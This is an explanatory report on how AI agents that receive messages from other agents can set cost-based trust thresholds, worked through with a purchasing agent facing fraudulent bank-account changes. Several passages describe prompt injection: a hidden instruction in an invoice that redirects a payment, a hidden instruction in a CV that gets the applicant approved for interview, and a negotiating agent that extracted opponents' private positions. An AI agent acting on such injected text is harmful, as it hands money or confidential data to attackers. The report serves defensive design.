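# Setting trust thresholds for AI agents that act on inputs from other agents

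## The decision an agent faces and the two errors it can make

A trust threshold is the degree of suspicion at which an AI agent stops acting on what it reads. Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to order parts, match invoices to deliveries and schedule payments. The agent receives a message from a long-standing supplier's agent that the supplier has changed banks and that the $40,000 due on Friday should go to a new account. The purchasing agent can update the account or refuse. If it updates the account and the request is fraudulent, a thief gets the $40,000. If it refuses and the request is genuine, the supplier is paid late and an employee in accounts has to spend an afternoon apologising by phone.

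People have been getting this decision wrong for years. In the usual pattern, as U.S. Bank describes it, criminals write from a supplier's real email account, reply to the latest thread with a customer and ask the customer to use new payment details. The customer receives its goods, pays the criminals and discovers the fraud when the supplier reports that it hasn't been paid. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put losses from business email compromise, which includes this fraud, at $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud. Software is now taking over the customer's role. According to PYMNTS, in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators that close binding deals with suppliers.

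### What an agent is and how messages reach it

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that produces text. The model becomes an agent when other software carries out some of that text as actions. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, defines an agent minimally as any program that calls tools and sends messages. A tool is any function the model can trigger, such as a web search or a bank transfer. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) describes an agentic system as also able to break a task into parts, retrieve data, update its memory and delegate work to other agents. The purchasing agent's most important tool edits a supplier's bank details. If this agent accepts a false message, it makes a payment based on it, whereas a chatbot could only repeat the message.

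An agent's principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it should follow, here the manufacturer. The supplier's agent is not a principal. Its message is an input, which is anything an agent reads and might act on, including documents, tool results and reports from other agents in the same company. Agents at different companies can exchange messages using shared standards. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines one for independent agents that may come from different vendors and cannot see each other's inner workings. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol is a similar standard for communication between a model and its tools. As Ghosh points out, these standards specify how to frame, address and transport a message, but the receiver must still work out whether to believe it.

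Whatever the route, the message ends up as text alongside the manufacturer's own instructions. This makes the agent vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. Programmers can fix a related weakness in databases by keeping commands and data strictly apart, but a language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent the attack.

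*A2AS* (2025) describes an obvious form of attack in the purchasing case, where a hidden instruction in a legitimate-looking invoice makes a finance assistant replace the vendor's account number with the attacker's. The assistant makes the change without anyone openly requesting it. Agents can also use prompt injection against each other. PYMNTS describes MIT-led research that ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which one of the high performers used prompt injection to extract its opponents' private negotiating positions.

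An input is hostile if the agent should not act on it because doing so would serve an attacker or cause harm. All other inputs are honest. These labels describe the input, not its sender. If a thief has used prompt injection on the supplier's agent, the message it sends with the false account number is hostile even though that agent has no ill intent.

### Three questions inside the word "trust"

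The question of whether to trust the bank-account request combines three separate questions: who sent it, whether the sender is entitled to make it, and whether its content is true.

Computer security has long dealt with sender and entitlement. Lampson (2006), in *Practical Principles for Computer Security*, phrases them as "Who said it?" (authentication) and "Who is trusted?" (authorisation). A digital signature deals with authentication. The supplier's agent, or a service acting for it, computes a code from the message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify that the holder of the secret key produced the code and that nobody altered the message on the way. From a valid signature, the purchasing agent therefore learns only that the request came unaltered from whoever controls the supplier's key.

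An agent's entitlement depends on rules, which may allow the supplier's sales agent to quote prices but not to redirect payments. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a $100 expense claim that needs approval from two of three designated signers. The agent that forwards the approval need not be one of the three. A thief would need two signers' keys to produce a valid approval, but could then do so even if the expense were not genuine.

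Zhu and colleagues ran a test of this kind with simulated tasks and the model Llama 4 Maverick. False claims led to actions only when the attacker controlled as many signers as the rule required, and then every false claim did. The design nearly guaranteed this result, since the tool verified signatures and had no access to the facts. The test also used only one model, which the researchers had selected partly for its behaviour. Still, it is a clear example of an input with the right sender and approvals but false content.

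ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026) describes one human precedent, in which an Australian construction firm paid a AU$900,000 invoice in 2024. The invoice came from the supplier's genuine email address, but criminals had compromised the supplier's system and the account details were theirs. The firm's bank recovered most of the money. If the supplier's system had signed its invoices automatically, this one could well have carried a valid signature.

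False content can also come from an authorized sender. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) puts models in charge of a simulated online business in which some suppliers are dishonest. One type charges for the full quantity but schedules only part of it for delivery. Such a supplier is who it claims to be and is entitled to confirm its own orders. GPT-5.5 sent 17 orders to suppliers of this type over the simulated year. Claude Opus 4.6 got one quote from one of them and never ordered.

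Ghosh tried to measure how many false messages get past existing protocols, using 712 built from real runs of agent software. Plain A2A accepted all 712, and models of six deployed protocols accepted between 504 and 712. Ghosh's own protocol, which backs each claim with records that the sending agent cannot write itself, accepted 10. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the test, which is a reason for some caution about the size of that margin. In all ten failures, the event cited had really happened but was later undone, as when a program passes its tests and somebody then breaks the code. Proof that the supplier's finance director approved an account in March is weak evidence about the right account in June. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in the formal attestations that companies' agents might exchange, which give the receiver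 more to assess but are still only the sender's assertions.

### Scores, thresholds and costs

The agent can rarely be certain whether an input is hostile, so it has to work with a probability. A check is any procedure that gives evidence on whether an input is hostile, such as a signature test, a classifier (a model trained to sort inputs into kinds), a question to the sender, or human review. IC3 advises businesses never to change payment details without verifying with the intended recipient, and calling the phone number already on file is one such check.

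Many checks return a score that is higher for more suspicious requests. Suppose the purchasing agent has a classifier that uses the wording of the request, the location of the new bank and the supplier's history to estimate the probability that the request is hostile. One request gets 0.3%, and another gets 14%. The threshold is the estimated probability above which the agent refuses to act.

An agent makes a false acceptance when it acts on a hostile input and a false rejection when it refuses an honest one. Suppose the purchasing agent receives 10,000 requests to change a bank account, 100 of them are hostile, and the threshold is 2%. These figures, like the others for this agent, are made up.

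| | Hostile requests (100) | Honest requests (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent accepts** | 20 false acceptances: a thief gets the payment | 8,910 correct acceptances |
| **Agent refuses** | 80 correct refusals | 990 false rejections: a supplier waits for its money |

The false acceptance rate is the share of hostile inputs that the agent accepts, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false rejection rate is the share of honest inputs that it refuses, here 990 out of 9,900, or 10%. Each rate comes from a single column of the table, so neither measures how common attacks are. The base rate does, because it is the share of all arriving inputs that are hostile, here 1%. Because the base rate is so low, most of the refusals that the accounts staff see affect honest suppliers. Only 80 of the 1,070 refused requests were hostile, so more than nine in ten were honest, even though the classifier catches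 four out of five hostile requests.

The cost ratio is the cost of one false acceptance divided by the cost of one false rejection. If a wrongly refused request costs $400 in staff time and late fees, and a wrongly accepted one costs the full $40,000, the ratio is 100. A short formula turns this ratio into a threshold, so a threshold that suits one use can be wrong for another with different costs, even if the test is the same. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Better Decisions through Science*, criticize HIV testing for this mistake. The thresholds came from screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes one pint, and stayed the same when the tests were used to diagnose people, where a false alarm frightens a healthy person.

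Besides accepting or refusing an input, the agent can hold it for review while a slower or better check runs. This will often be sensible for a change of bank account. But review takes time, and the agent still needs a cut-off to decide which requests to hold.

### Trading one error for the other

If 20 payments to thieves seem too many, the manufacturer can lower the threshold so that the agent refuses on weaker suspicion. It can also raise it, if suppliers complain. With the same classifier and the same 10,000 requests, three settings might give these results:

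| Threshold | Hostile requests refused | Honest requests refused | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 2% | 50 | 198 |
| 2% | 80% | 10% | 20 | 990 |
| 0.5% | 95% | 30% | 5 | 2,970 |

Going from 2% to 0.5% stops 15 more thefts and turns away 1,980 more honest suppliers. No row is better than another on both counts.

A standard way to draw this is the ROC curve, short for receiver operating characteristic. Put the share of honest inputs refused on the horizontal axis and the share of hostile inputs refused on the vertical one. Each threshold then gives one point: 2 across and 50 up, 10 across and 80 up, 30 across and 95 up. The curve through them starts at the bottom left, where the agent refuses nothing, and ends at the top right, where it refuses everything. A worthless check refuses the same share of both kinds at every setting, which makes a straight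 diagonal, and the more the curve bows above that diagonal the better the check. Swets and colleagues trace the method to the Second World War, when it served to assess how well radar equipment distinguished enemy planes from noise. (Air defence crews face the same trade with an aircraft they cannot identify.)

Changing the threshold moves the agent along its curve. Reducing both errors requires a better check, which has a different curve. Suppose calling the number on file exposes 97 of the 100 hostile requests and leads the agent to refuse only 1% of the honest ones, mostly because nobody picks up. That makes 3 false acceptances and 99 false rejections, fewer of each than the classifier produces at any of its three settings. The curve does not include the staff time the calls take.

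Lowering an agent's threshold for acting on claims does not make it better at telling true claims from false ones, as data from Zhu and colleagues illustrate. They gave models pairs of tasks with the same visible claim, true in one task and false in the other. When the claim carried an authenticated, delegated approval, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the guarded action, such as a payment, 33 to 42 percentage points more often on false claims, and Nemotron 3 Super did so 33 to 38 points more often. The increase on true claims was about the same, so both models moved along the diagonal on an ROC plot. The approval made the models more willing to act, but it could not help them tell true claims from false ones because the two tasks in each pair looked identical.

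A separate test had the opposite result. A label presenting the sender's identity cut Nemotron's actions on false claims from 50% to zero, but its actions on true claims fell by 57 points. A supposedly meaningless control label also swung Nemotron's behaviour, so the identity information may not have been the cause. In either case, an evaluation that reported only the false claims would have wrongly credited the label with an improvement.

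### The trouble with "false positive"

Most published error rates use the terms "false positive" and "false negative", whose meanings swap between fields. Publications from NIST, the US standards institute, use "false positive" for both kinds of error. NIST's glossary entry *False Positive* includes the case of a security tool that classifies benign content as malicious, which in the purchasing example means turning away the honest supplier. In NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors*, about fingerprint and face recognition, a false positive is a stranger unlocking your phone, which corresponds to paying the thief. The meanings differ because a positive is an alarm in an attack detector but a match with the owner in a phone lock. A vendor who advertises one false positive in 10,000 could mean either error, so a buyer should ask which.

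Words for the threshold have the same problem. Raising a phone's threshold keeps more people out because its score measures similarity to the owner, but raising the purchasing agent's threshold lets more requests in because its score measures suspicion. Swets and colleagues call a cut-off "lenient" when it triggers an alarm readily, though a supplier whose requests are refused would probably call it strict. This report therefore uses "false acceptance" and "false rejection" throughout, and a lower threshold always means that the agent refuses more.

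## Calculating a threshold from the costs of the two errors

The purchasing agent's classifier gave one request to change a supplier's bank account a 0.3% probability of being hostile, and another 14%. To act on those probabilities, the agent also needs to know the cost of each mistake. Elkan (2001) states the standard rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. An action's expected cost is the sum of the costs of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

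### From two costs to one threshold

Let p be the probability that an input is hostile. Accepting the input is a mistake only if it is hostile, so accepting has an expected cost of p × (cost of a false acceptance). Refusing it is a mistake only if it is honest, so refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false rejection). The agent should therefore accept when

p × (cost of a false acceptance) < (1 − p) × (cost of a false rejection)

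A false acceptance costs the manufacturer $40,000 and a false rejection costs $400. For the request with a 0.3% chance of being illegitimate, accepting has an expected cost of $120 and refusing about $399, so the agent should change the account. For the request with a 14% chance, accepting has an expected cost of $5,600 and refusing $344, so the agent should refuse.

The threshold is the value of p at which the two sides are equal. Dividing both sides by the cost of a false rejection leaves p × R = 1 − p, where R is the cost ratio, and solving for p gives

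threshold = 1 / (1 + R)

At a ratio of 100 to 1, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%. If the two errors cost the same, it is 50%, and at 1,000 to 1, it is about 0.1%.

A 1% threshold means refusing requests that are 98% likely to be honest. This is rational because accepting such a request carries a 2% chance of losing $40,000, an expected cost of $800, which is about twice the expected cost of refusing it. Elkan makes the same point about banks, which can rationally decline a large credit card purchase that is probably legitimate. The three settings in the earlier example also fit the formula. Over 10,000 requests, the two kinds of error together cost about $2.08 million with a threshold of 10%, $1.20 million at 2% and $1.39 million at 0.5%.

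The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both, or counting them in staff hours instead of dollars, doesn't change it. Each cost must be the difference between two outcomes for the same input. The cost of a false acceptance is what the manufacturer loses by accepting a hostile request, minus what it would have lost by refusing that request. If refusing a hostile request also takes $400 of staff time, the difference is $39,600 and the ratio is 99.

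Elkan shows how easy it is to assign costs inconsistently, using a cost table published with a set of German loan data. The table listed a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same after either refusal. As a result, the difference in cost between two sample groups of four customers came out as 6 when it should have been 8. The mistake did not change the threshold, because the difference between the costs of lending and refusing was still correct for each type of customer, but anyone who used the table to forecast losses would have got the wrong total.

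The ratio can also change from one input to the next. In another of Elkan's examples, a bank that approves a card purchase loses the full amount if the purchase is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if the purchase is legitimate. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent purchase and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It should therefore refuse a $100 purchase when the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 purchase when it is above about 2%. The threshold barely falls further for larger purchases, because the earnings from legitimate purchases grow along with the possible loss.

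### The same rule in terms of evidence

Many checks report a verdict instead of a probability, and a vendor can say only how often the verdict is right in tests. The rule is easier to apply to these checks when restated with a likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which a piece of evidence appears among hostile inputs divided by the rate among honest ones. At its 2% setting, the purchasing agent's classifier flags 80% of hostile requests and 10% of honest ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 8.

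Bayes' rule says that the odds of hostility after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. With a base rate of 1%, the odds beforehand are 1 to 99. A flag makes them 8 to 99, a probability of about 7.5%, which matches the 80 hostile requests among the 1,070 refused in the earlier example. The agent should refuse when the odds are worse than 1 to R, and rearranging gives

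refuse if likelihood ratio > (1 − base rate) / (base rate × R)

Suppose the cost ratio is 100 and one input in 1,000 is hostile. The right-hand side is 999/100, so the agent should refuse only if the evidence favours hostility by at least about 10 to 1. If one input in 10 is hostile, the right-hand side is 9/100, so the agent should refuse unless the evidence favours honesty by at least about 11 to 1. With no evidence either way, the agent should refuse only if the base rate of hostile inputs is above the threshold itself, 1 in 101.

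This can mean that a decent check makes no difference to the agent's decision. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a request that the classifier has flagged is only 0.8% likely to be hostile, so the agent should accept it anyway. At 1 in 10, a request that the classifier has passed is still 2.4% likely to be hostile, so the agent should refuse it. In both cases, the manufacturer needs stronger evidence.

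A score that is already a probability reflects the base rate in the classifier's training data, so it needs correcting if the base rate changes. Elkan proves a formula for this, which is equivalent to multiplying the score's odds by the new base odds and dividing by the old. Suppose a wave of fraud raises the share of hostile requests from 1% to 5%. The request that scored 0.3% is now about 1.5% likely to be hostile. The threshold stays the same because the costs have not changed, so an agent that accepted the request last month should now refuse it.

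Elkan's formula assumes that hostile inputs become more common but otherwise look the same as before. The equivalent assumption is reasonable for many diseases, but it is less reasonable for fraud, since a new wave of fraud may well come from somebody who has found a new way to write the message.

### Adding review as a third option

An agent that can hold a request must also weigh the cost of holding it. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970, reprinted in Agrawala, 1977) gives a rule for this choice in pattern recognition systems, such as machines that read printed pages. A machine that is unsure of a character can leave it for a second scan or for a person. Chow showed that it should do so whenever the probability of its best guess is below 1 − t, where t is the cost of withholding a decision divided by the cost of an error. If manual inspection costs a tenth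 as much as an error, the machine should withhold any guess that is less than 90% likely to be right.

This version assumes that all errors cost the same. When they don't, the agent can compare the expected costs of accepting, rejecting and reviewing. Suppose a false rejection costs 1, a false acceptance 100 and a review 0.5, and assume for now that review always gives the right answer. Real reviewers make mistakes, which lowers the value of review. For the purchasing agent, a review would be a $200 phone call.

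| Probability that the input is hostile | Cost of accepting | Cost of refusing | Cost of review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.3 | 0.997 | 0.5 | Accept |
| 1% | 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | Review |
| 14% | 14 | 0.86 | 0.5 | Review |
| 60% | 60 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Refuse |

Accepting has a lower expected loss than review when 100p is below 0.5, so the agent accepts when p is below 0.5%. Refusing has a lower expected loss than review when 1 − p is below 0.5, so the agent refuses when p is above 50%. The agent sends everything in between to review, including the 14% request that it would have refused if review were not an option.

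In the earlier example, 3,065 of the 10,000 requests scored above 0.5%. Reviewing all of them would cost $613,000, and the five thefts among the accepted requests would cost another $200,000. The total, $813,000, is about a third less than the $1.20 million cost of errors at the best of the three settings without review. Reviewing every request by phone would cost $2 million, more than the fraud and delays it would prevent.

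The returns diminish as the agent sends more requests to review. At the 0.5% cut-off, one request in 200 is hostile, so stopping one $40,000 theft takes 200 calls at $200 each, or $40,000. Any further calls would cost more than they saved. Chow found the same pattern in general, with the first errors taking few rejections to remove and the last few taking many.

Rezvanjoo (2026), in *The Threshold Is a Price, Not a Percentage*, applies Chow's rule to an AI agent that handles customer-support tickets, using invented costs. Asking a specialist costs £4 and botching a routine refund costs £15, so the agent should ask when it is less than 73% sure. Botching a report of a stolen account costs £2,000, so the agent should ask when it is less than 99.8% sure. Rezvanjoo complains that most agent configurations have a single cut-off for all decisions, such as 90%. With that cut-off, an agent that was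 90% sure about the stolen account would act without asking, accepting an expected loss of £200 to save £4.

The agent may also be wrong about which kind of ticket it has. If a ticket that looks like a refund request has a 1% chance of being an account theft, that chance alone adds £20 to the expected cost of handling it without help. Rezvanjoo advises calculating a ticket's expected cost from every kind it might be, and assuming the worst plausible kind when in doubt.

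### When review is slow

Delay is part of the cost of a review. If suppliers start to complain about waiting and the total cost of a review rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the agent should accept below 0.8% and refuse above 20%. At 0.95, the range for review shrinks to between 0.95% and 5%. Above about 0.99 it disappears, and the agent is back to a single threshold of 1%. (Delaying a thief costs nothing, so if part of the price is delay, the upper cut-offs should be somewhat higher than these.)

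A deadline can rule out review. Suppose the payment is due on Friday and nobody at the supplier can answer the phone until Monday. An honest supplier is then paid late whether the agent refuses or waits, and if it waits, the manufacturer also has to pay for the call. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) treats the cost of gathering evidence and the cost of wrong decisions as parts of one total. He notes a similar problem in farming, where an experiment that tests one thing at a time may take so long that the result is almost worthless.

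### When the probabilities are wrong

All these cut-offs depend on a request scored at 1% being hostile one time in a hundred. Many classifiers don't meet this condition. Elkan notes that naive Bayesian classifiers, a common type, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, though they usually rank cases in the right order. Elkan suggests leaving the classifier unchanged and using data to find which score corresponds to the threshold.

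Chow's paper contains another way to spot the problem. If the scores are right, adding up the probabilities for all accepted requests gives the expected number of false acceptances before anyone investigates a case. At the 2% setting, the agent accepts 8,930 requests, and their scores should add up to about 20. If the manufacturer later discovers 60 thefts among them, the scores understate the risk.

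Chow's rule is no longer guaranteed to give the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows this and proposes a separate cut-off for each class, which gives a better tradeoff. An agent that already has different cut-offs for accepting and refusing can use this approach by tuning each one against its own record of mistakes.

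### Fixing an error rate instead

Some organisations cannot or will not assign costs to the two errors. The usual alternative comes from *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933). Neyman and Pearson looked for rules of behaviour that would not be wrong too often in the long run, without trying to know whether any particular hypothesis is true. Their method fixes the rate of one error at a tolerable level and then makes the other as rare as possible. For an agent, that could mean accepting at most 5% of hostile inputs and, within that limit, refusing as few honest ones as it can.

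They proved that the best rule of this kind is always a cut-off on the likelihood ratio. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Neyman-Pearson lemma*, notes that people often call this result the fundamental lemma of mathematical statistics. The idea behind it resembles shopping on a budget. Here are the purchasing agent's 10,000 requests again, sorted by score:

| Score | Hostile requests | Honest requests | Honest requests per hostile one |
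|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | 5 | 6,930 | 1,386 |
| 0.5% to 2% | 15 | 1,980 | 132 |
| 2% to 10% | 30 | 792 | 26 |
| Above 10% | 50 | 198 | 4 |

The manufacturer wants to accept as many honest requests as possible without exceeding the number of hostile requests it will tolerate. It should start with the top row of the table, where there are 1,386 honest requests for each hostile one, and work down until it reaches that limit. A limit of 5% covers only the top row. Replacing any of those requests with requests from lower rows would let in fewer honest requests for the same number of hostile ones.

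The method needs neither prices nor a base rate, which is an advantage because attackers control the base rate. The 5% limit holds whether thieves send ten requests or ten thousand, as long as the new attacks resemble those in the test data. An auditor can also check a promised error rate more easily than an estimate of what a lost supplier is worth. But a fixed rate doesn't limit the total number of thefts. At 5%, an average of 500 would succeed out of ten thousand attempts, compared with less than one out of ten. If somebody noticed that attacks had become more common, the cost rule would become stricter.

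Wald (1942), in *On the Principles of Statistical Inference*, offers a third approach for people who know the costs but doubt that prior beliefs, such as a base rate, can be meaningfully quantified. It chooses the rule whose worst expected loss is smallest. At the purchasing agent's 0.5% setting, the expected loss per request would be $2,000 if every request were hostile and $120 if every request were honest. Wald's approach would lower the threshold until the two losses were equal. The agent would then refuse well over 30% of honest suppliers to guard against a wave of attacks that might never happen. This seems excessive for a manufacturer with years of payment records, but less so for an agent that takes messages from anyone on the internet.

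### The cost ratio hidden in a fixed rate

Choosing an error rate still implies a judgment about how bad a theft is compared with a wrongly refused request. If the manufacturer sets its limit at 5%, it accepts the requests in the top row of the table and refuses those in the second. It therefore turns away 1,980 honest suppliers to stop 15 thefts, which makes sense only if a theft is at least 132 times as bad as a wrongly refused request. Accepting the top row also implies that a theft is less than 1,386 times as bad. A limit of 20% would imply a ratio between 26 and 132. By the manufacturer's figures, the ratio is 100, so if it believes them, a 5% limit is too strict.

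More generally, refusing whenever the likelihood ratio is above k implies a cost ratio of (1 − base rate) / (base rate × k). This ratio changes with the base rate even when the costs themselves don't. If only one request in 1,000 were hostile, the same 5% limit would imply that a theft was at least 1,332 times as bad as a false rejection. If one in 10 were hostile, a ratio of 12 would be enough to justify the limit.

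Wald showed that, in simple problems where a single best family of tests exists, changing the costs alters only how much the rule rejects, and the rule remains one of Neyman and Pearson's best tests. Maloof (2003) found a similar result in practice in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal and unknown*, where moving the threshold and adjusting the costs produced classifiers on the same ROC curve. Both methods therefore give the same set of options, and anyone who inherits a fixed error rate can work out the cost ratio it implies and ask whether the organisation would defend it.

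Neyman and Pearson recalled a problem from Laplace about how many judges' votes a court should need to convict. They wrote that whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to acquit a guilty one depends on things like the punishment and the danger from released criminals. Mathematics could show how to control the two risks, but the investigator had to decide how to balance them.

### If the costs are guesses

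The cost rule can turn made-up costs into a precise-looking threshold. Wald conceded in 1950 that numerical losses can be hard to set, especially when the decision is whether to accept a scientific hypothesis. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare*, describes both costs and probabilities as unknown in many applications, so someone has to estimate both. The loss from a diverted payment is easier to estimate than most other losses, such as the harm from annoying a supplier.

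A practical way to handle uncertain costs is to try a range of them and see whether the decision changes. Suppose the manufacturer thinks the ratio is about 100 but could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 300. The threshold then lies between 3.2% and 0.33%. The request at 0.3% is acceptable at every threshold in this range and the one at 14% at none, so better estimates would not change either decision. For requests in between, review is a sensible default if it is cheap enough.

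The manufacturer can do the same for its overall setting. This table gives the total cost of errors over 10,000 requests, keeping the cost of a false rejection at $400:

| Threshold | If a theft costs $12,000 (ratio 30) | If it costs $40,000 (ratio 100) | If it costs $120,000 (ratio 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $679,000 | $2,079,000 | $6,079,000 |
| 2% | $636,000 | $1,196,000 | $2,796,000 |
| 0.5% | $1,248,000 | $1,388,000 | $1,788,000 |

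The 2% setting is the cheapest of the three for any ratio between 26 and 132, so a manufacturer doesn't need to know whether the true ratio is 40 or 120, only whether it could be above 132. The table also shows that choosing 0.5% when another setting would have been better wastes at most about $610,000, while choosing 10% could waste about $4.3 million, so a manufacturer that has no idea what the ratio is should lean towards the lower threshold.

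Sometimes the range is too wide for the check to settle anything. Rezvanjoo thinks that if a team cannot estimate the cost of a mistake for some class of decisions, the agent is not ready to make them alone. That seems right for payments, where the team can usually ask a person.

### Weighting inputs instead of blocking them

A more fundamental objection is that a threshold discards information. Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Model Agents*, argue that trust should be a continuous weight, not a gate. Their agents manage mobile phone networks and report to each other on the state of each cell, the area one antenna serves. In their example, thousands of devices try to reconnect at once after an outage. The control channels jam and ordinary data traffic collapses. One agent looks only at traffic, so it reports that the cell is idle. An energy-saving agent acts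 on the report and switches off capacity, which turns the congestion into an outage.

Under this proposal, the receiver gives a report more weight the more confident the sender says it is, and less weight the further the report departs from what the receiver would expect, given the data the sender can see. In a test with small language models, this method isolated a mistaken agent even though three of its four neighbours agreed with it. A gate that judged reports by how much they differed ranked every mistaken agent above the one that was right. The test simulated only one type of failure, but it shows that a badly chosen gate can block the wrong messages.

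Weighting is clearly better for estimates. Suppose two reliable agents estimate the load on a cell at 40% and 44%, and a doubtful one estimates it at 80%. Giving the doubtful report a tenth of the weight of the others moves the average from 42% to about 44%. This small shift does little harm if the report is wrong, but still moves the estimate in the right direction if it is right, and the agent can adjust further when the next report arrives.

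A payment is different, because the agent cannot average its way out of the choice. It could send half the money, but that does not help. For the request at 14%, paying in full has an expected cost of $5,600 and paying nothing $344. If the costs scale with the amount, paying half costs the average of the two, $2,972. Any compromise falls between the two extremes, so one of the extremes is always at least as good. (Sending $1 and phoning the supplier to ask whether it arrived is a different matter, but that is a review.)

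The energy-saving agent in Chergui and colleagues' example also faces a choice of this kind: it must either switch off the capacity or leave it on. They assign a cost of 1.00 to treating a congested cell as idle, and 0.15 to treating an idle cell as congested. If a cell can only be congested or idle, then by the threshold formula the agent should leave the capacity on whenever the probability of congestion is above 13%. The weights help the agent estimate that probability from several conflicting reports, and it then uses the threshold to decide what to do.

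An agent should not discard a message it declines to act on. A refused request to redirect $40,000 is still evidence that somebody may have broken into the supplier's email, and the purchasing agent should be more suspicious of the next message from that address.

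## Pricing the errors: the value of what is protected and how far a mistake spreads

So far, the purchasing agent's threshold has been based on two round numbers, $40,000 for paying a thief and $400 for turning away an honest supplier. But an agent that handles orders, invoices and account changes gets requests of very different sizes, so each kind of request needs its own pair of costs.

### Building up the two costs

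A false acceptance puts something of value within an attacker's reach. The attacker rarely gets all of it, because somebody notices the theft, and a bank or a backup may restore part of what the attacker did get. On the other hand, there may be more than one victim. If the agent writes a false account number into a register that other companies use, they will pay the thief too. Multiplying these estimates gives an expected loss:

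cost of a false acceptance = value exposed × share lost × share of the loss beyond recovery × number of victims

The cost of a false rejection is a sum:

cost of a false rejection = delay + lost business + lost cooperation

Delay covers late fees and the staff time spent resolving the problem. Lost business is the chance that a sale or delivery falls through, multiplied by its value. Lost cooperation comes later and is easy to miss because no single refusal causes it. If the agent keeps refusing a supplier's messages, the supplier may raise its prices or offer its spare stock to somebody else. Employees may start buying things on their own credit cards, which avoids the agent's checks as well as its refusals.

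Suppose a workshop agent asks the purchasing agent to buy $50 of drill bits from an online shop that may be fake. On the same day, a message asks it to change the bank account of a supplier that will receive $5 million this month in four weekly payments. With invented figures, the two requests work out like this:

| | $50 order | $5 million account change |
|---|---|---|
| Value exposed | $50 | $5,000,000 |
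| Share lost before anyone notices | 100% | 50% |
| Share of the loss beyond recovery | 80% | 60% |
| Number of victims | 1 | 2 |
| **Cost of a false acceptance** | **$40** | **$3,000,000** |
| Delay | $6 | $2,000 |
| Lost business | $2 | $6,000 |
| Lost cooperation | $2 | $4,000 |
| **Cost of a false rejection** | **$10** | **$12,000** |
| **Cost ratio** | **4** | **250** |
| **Threshold** | **20%** | **0.4%** |

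The large supplier would complain after about two missing payments. By then half the money would be gone, and the bank might recover 40% of that. A sister company pays the same supplier similar amounts from the same register, which doubles the loss. A request for drill bits should therefore go through even if it has a 14% chance of being hostile, but for the account change even a 0.5% chance is too high.

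The stake is 100,000 times larger for the account change, but the cost ratio is only about 60 times larger, because refusing an honest supplier who is owed $5 million also costs more. If a manufacturer updated the cost of a theft but kept the $10 cost of a refused order, the ratio would be 300,000 and the threshold about 0.0003%, so its agent would refuse practically everything.

Lost business and lost cooperation are the hardest figures to estimate. If both were three times as large for the account change, the threshold would rise from 0.4% to about 1.1%. The manufacturer can also change some of these figures. For example, capping how much one accepted message can move lowers the share lost and so raises the threshold.

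Engineers who rate software flaws look at similar factors. INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from Spain's national cybersecurity institute to a widely used scoring system, lists how well a system can recover from an attack, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and "value density". Value density is diffuse or concentrated, depending on what the attacker gains control of in a single successful attack. It strongly affects the threshold, and the clearest example comes from air defence.

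### One valuable target or many smaller ones

In 1993 the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, studied how armed forces avoid firing on their own side. Its chapter *Avoiding Fratricide* compares point defence, in which fighter pilots guard a single vital target such as an aircraft carrier, with area defence, in which they help to defend a large region.

Shooting down a friendly aircraft is equally bad in carrier defence and area defence, but letting an enemy past is much worse when defending a carrier. One attacker that reaches a carrier may disable it for a long time, and if the carrier sinks, its aircraft and crew may be lost too. The Office's example of area defence was NATO's plan for Europe, where an intruder that got past the first fighters might still have to get through a belt of missiles, more fighters in the rear and short-range weapons around the most valuable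 sites. Most of the sites were also dispersed enough that losing one mattered far less than losing a carrier. The carrier's pilots therefore follow a stricter rule about aircraft they cannot identify.

Later defences lower the cost of a false acceptance for an agent as well. Suppose the manufacturer's bank stops half of the fraudulent payments that reach it. Paying a thief then costs $20,000 on average instead of $40,000, the ratio falls from 100 to 50, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 2%. The higher threshold is justified only if the bank catches fraud that the agent missed. A bank that lets a payment through because the customer's own agent approved it adds no protection, so the manufacturer would have no reason to raise its threshold.

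The Office also found a military equivalent of lost cooperation. Soldiers who have seen friendly fire can become too cautious, and some analysts believe this caution does more damage than the direct losses. An estimate that counts only destroyed aircraft would miss that damage.

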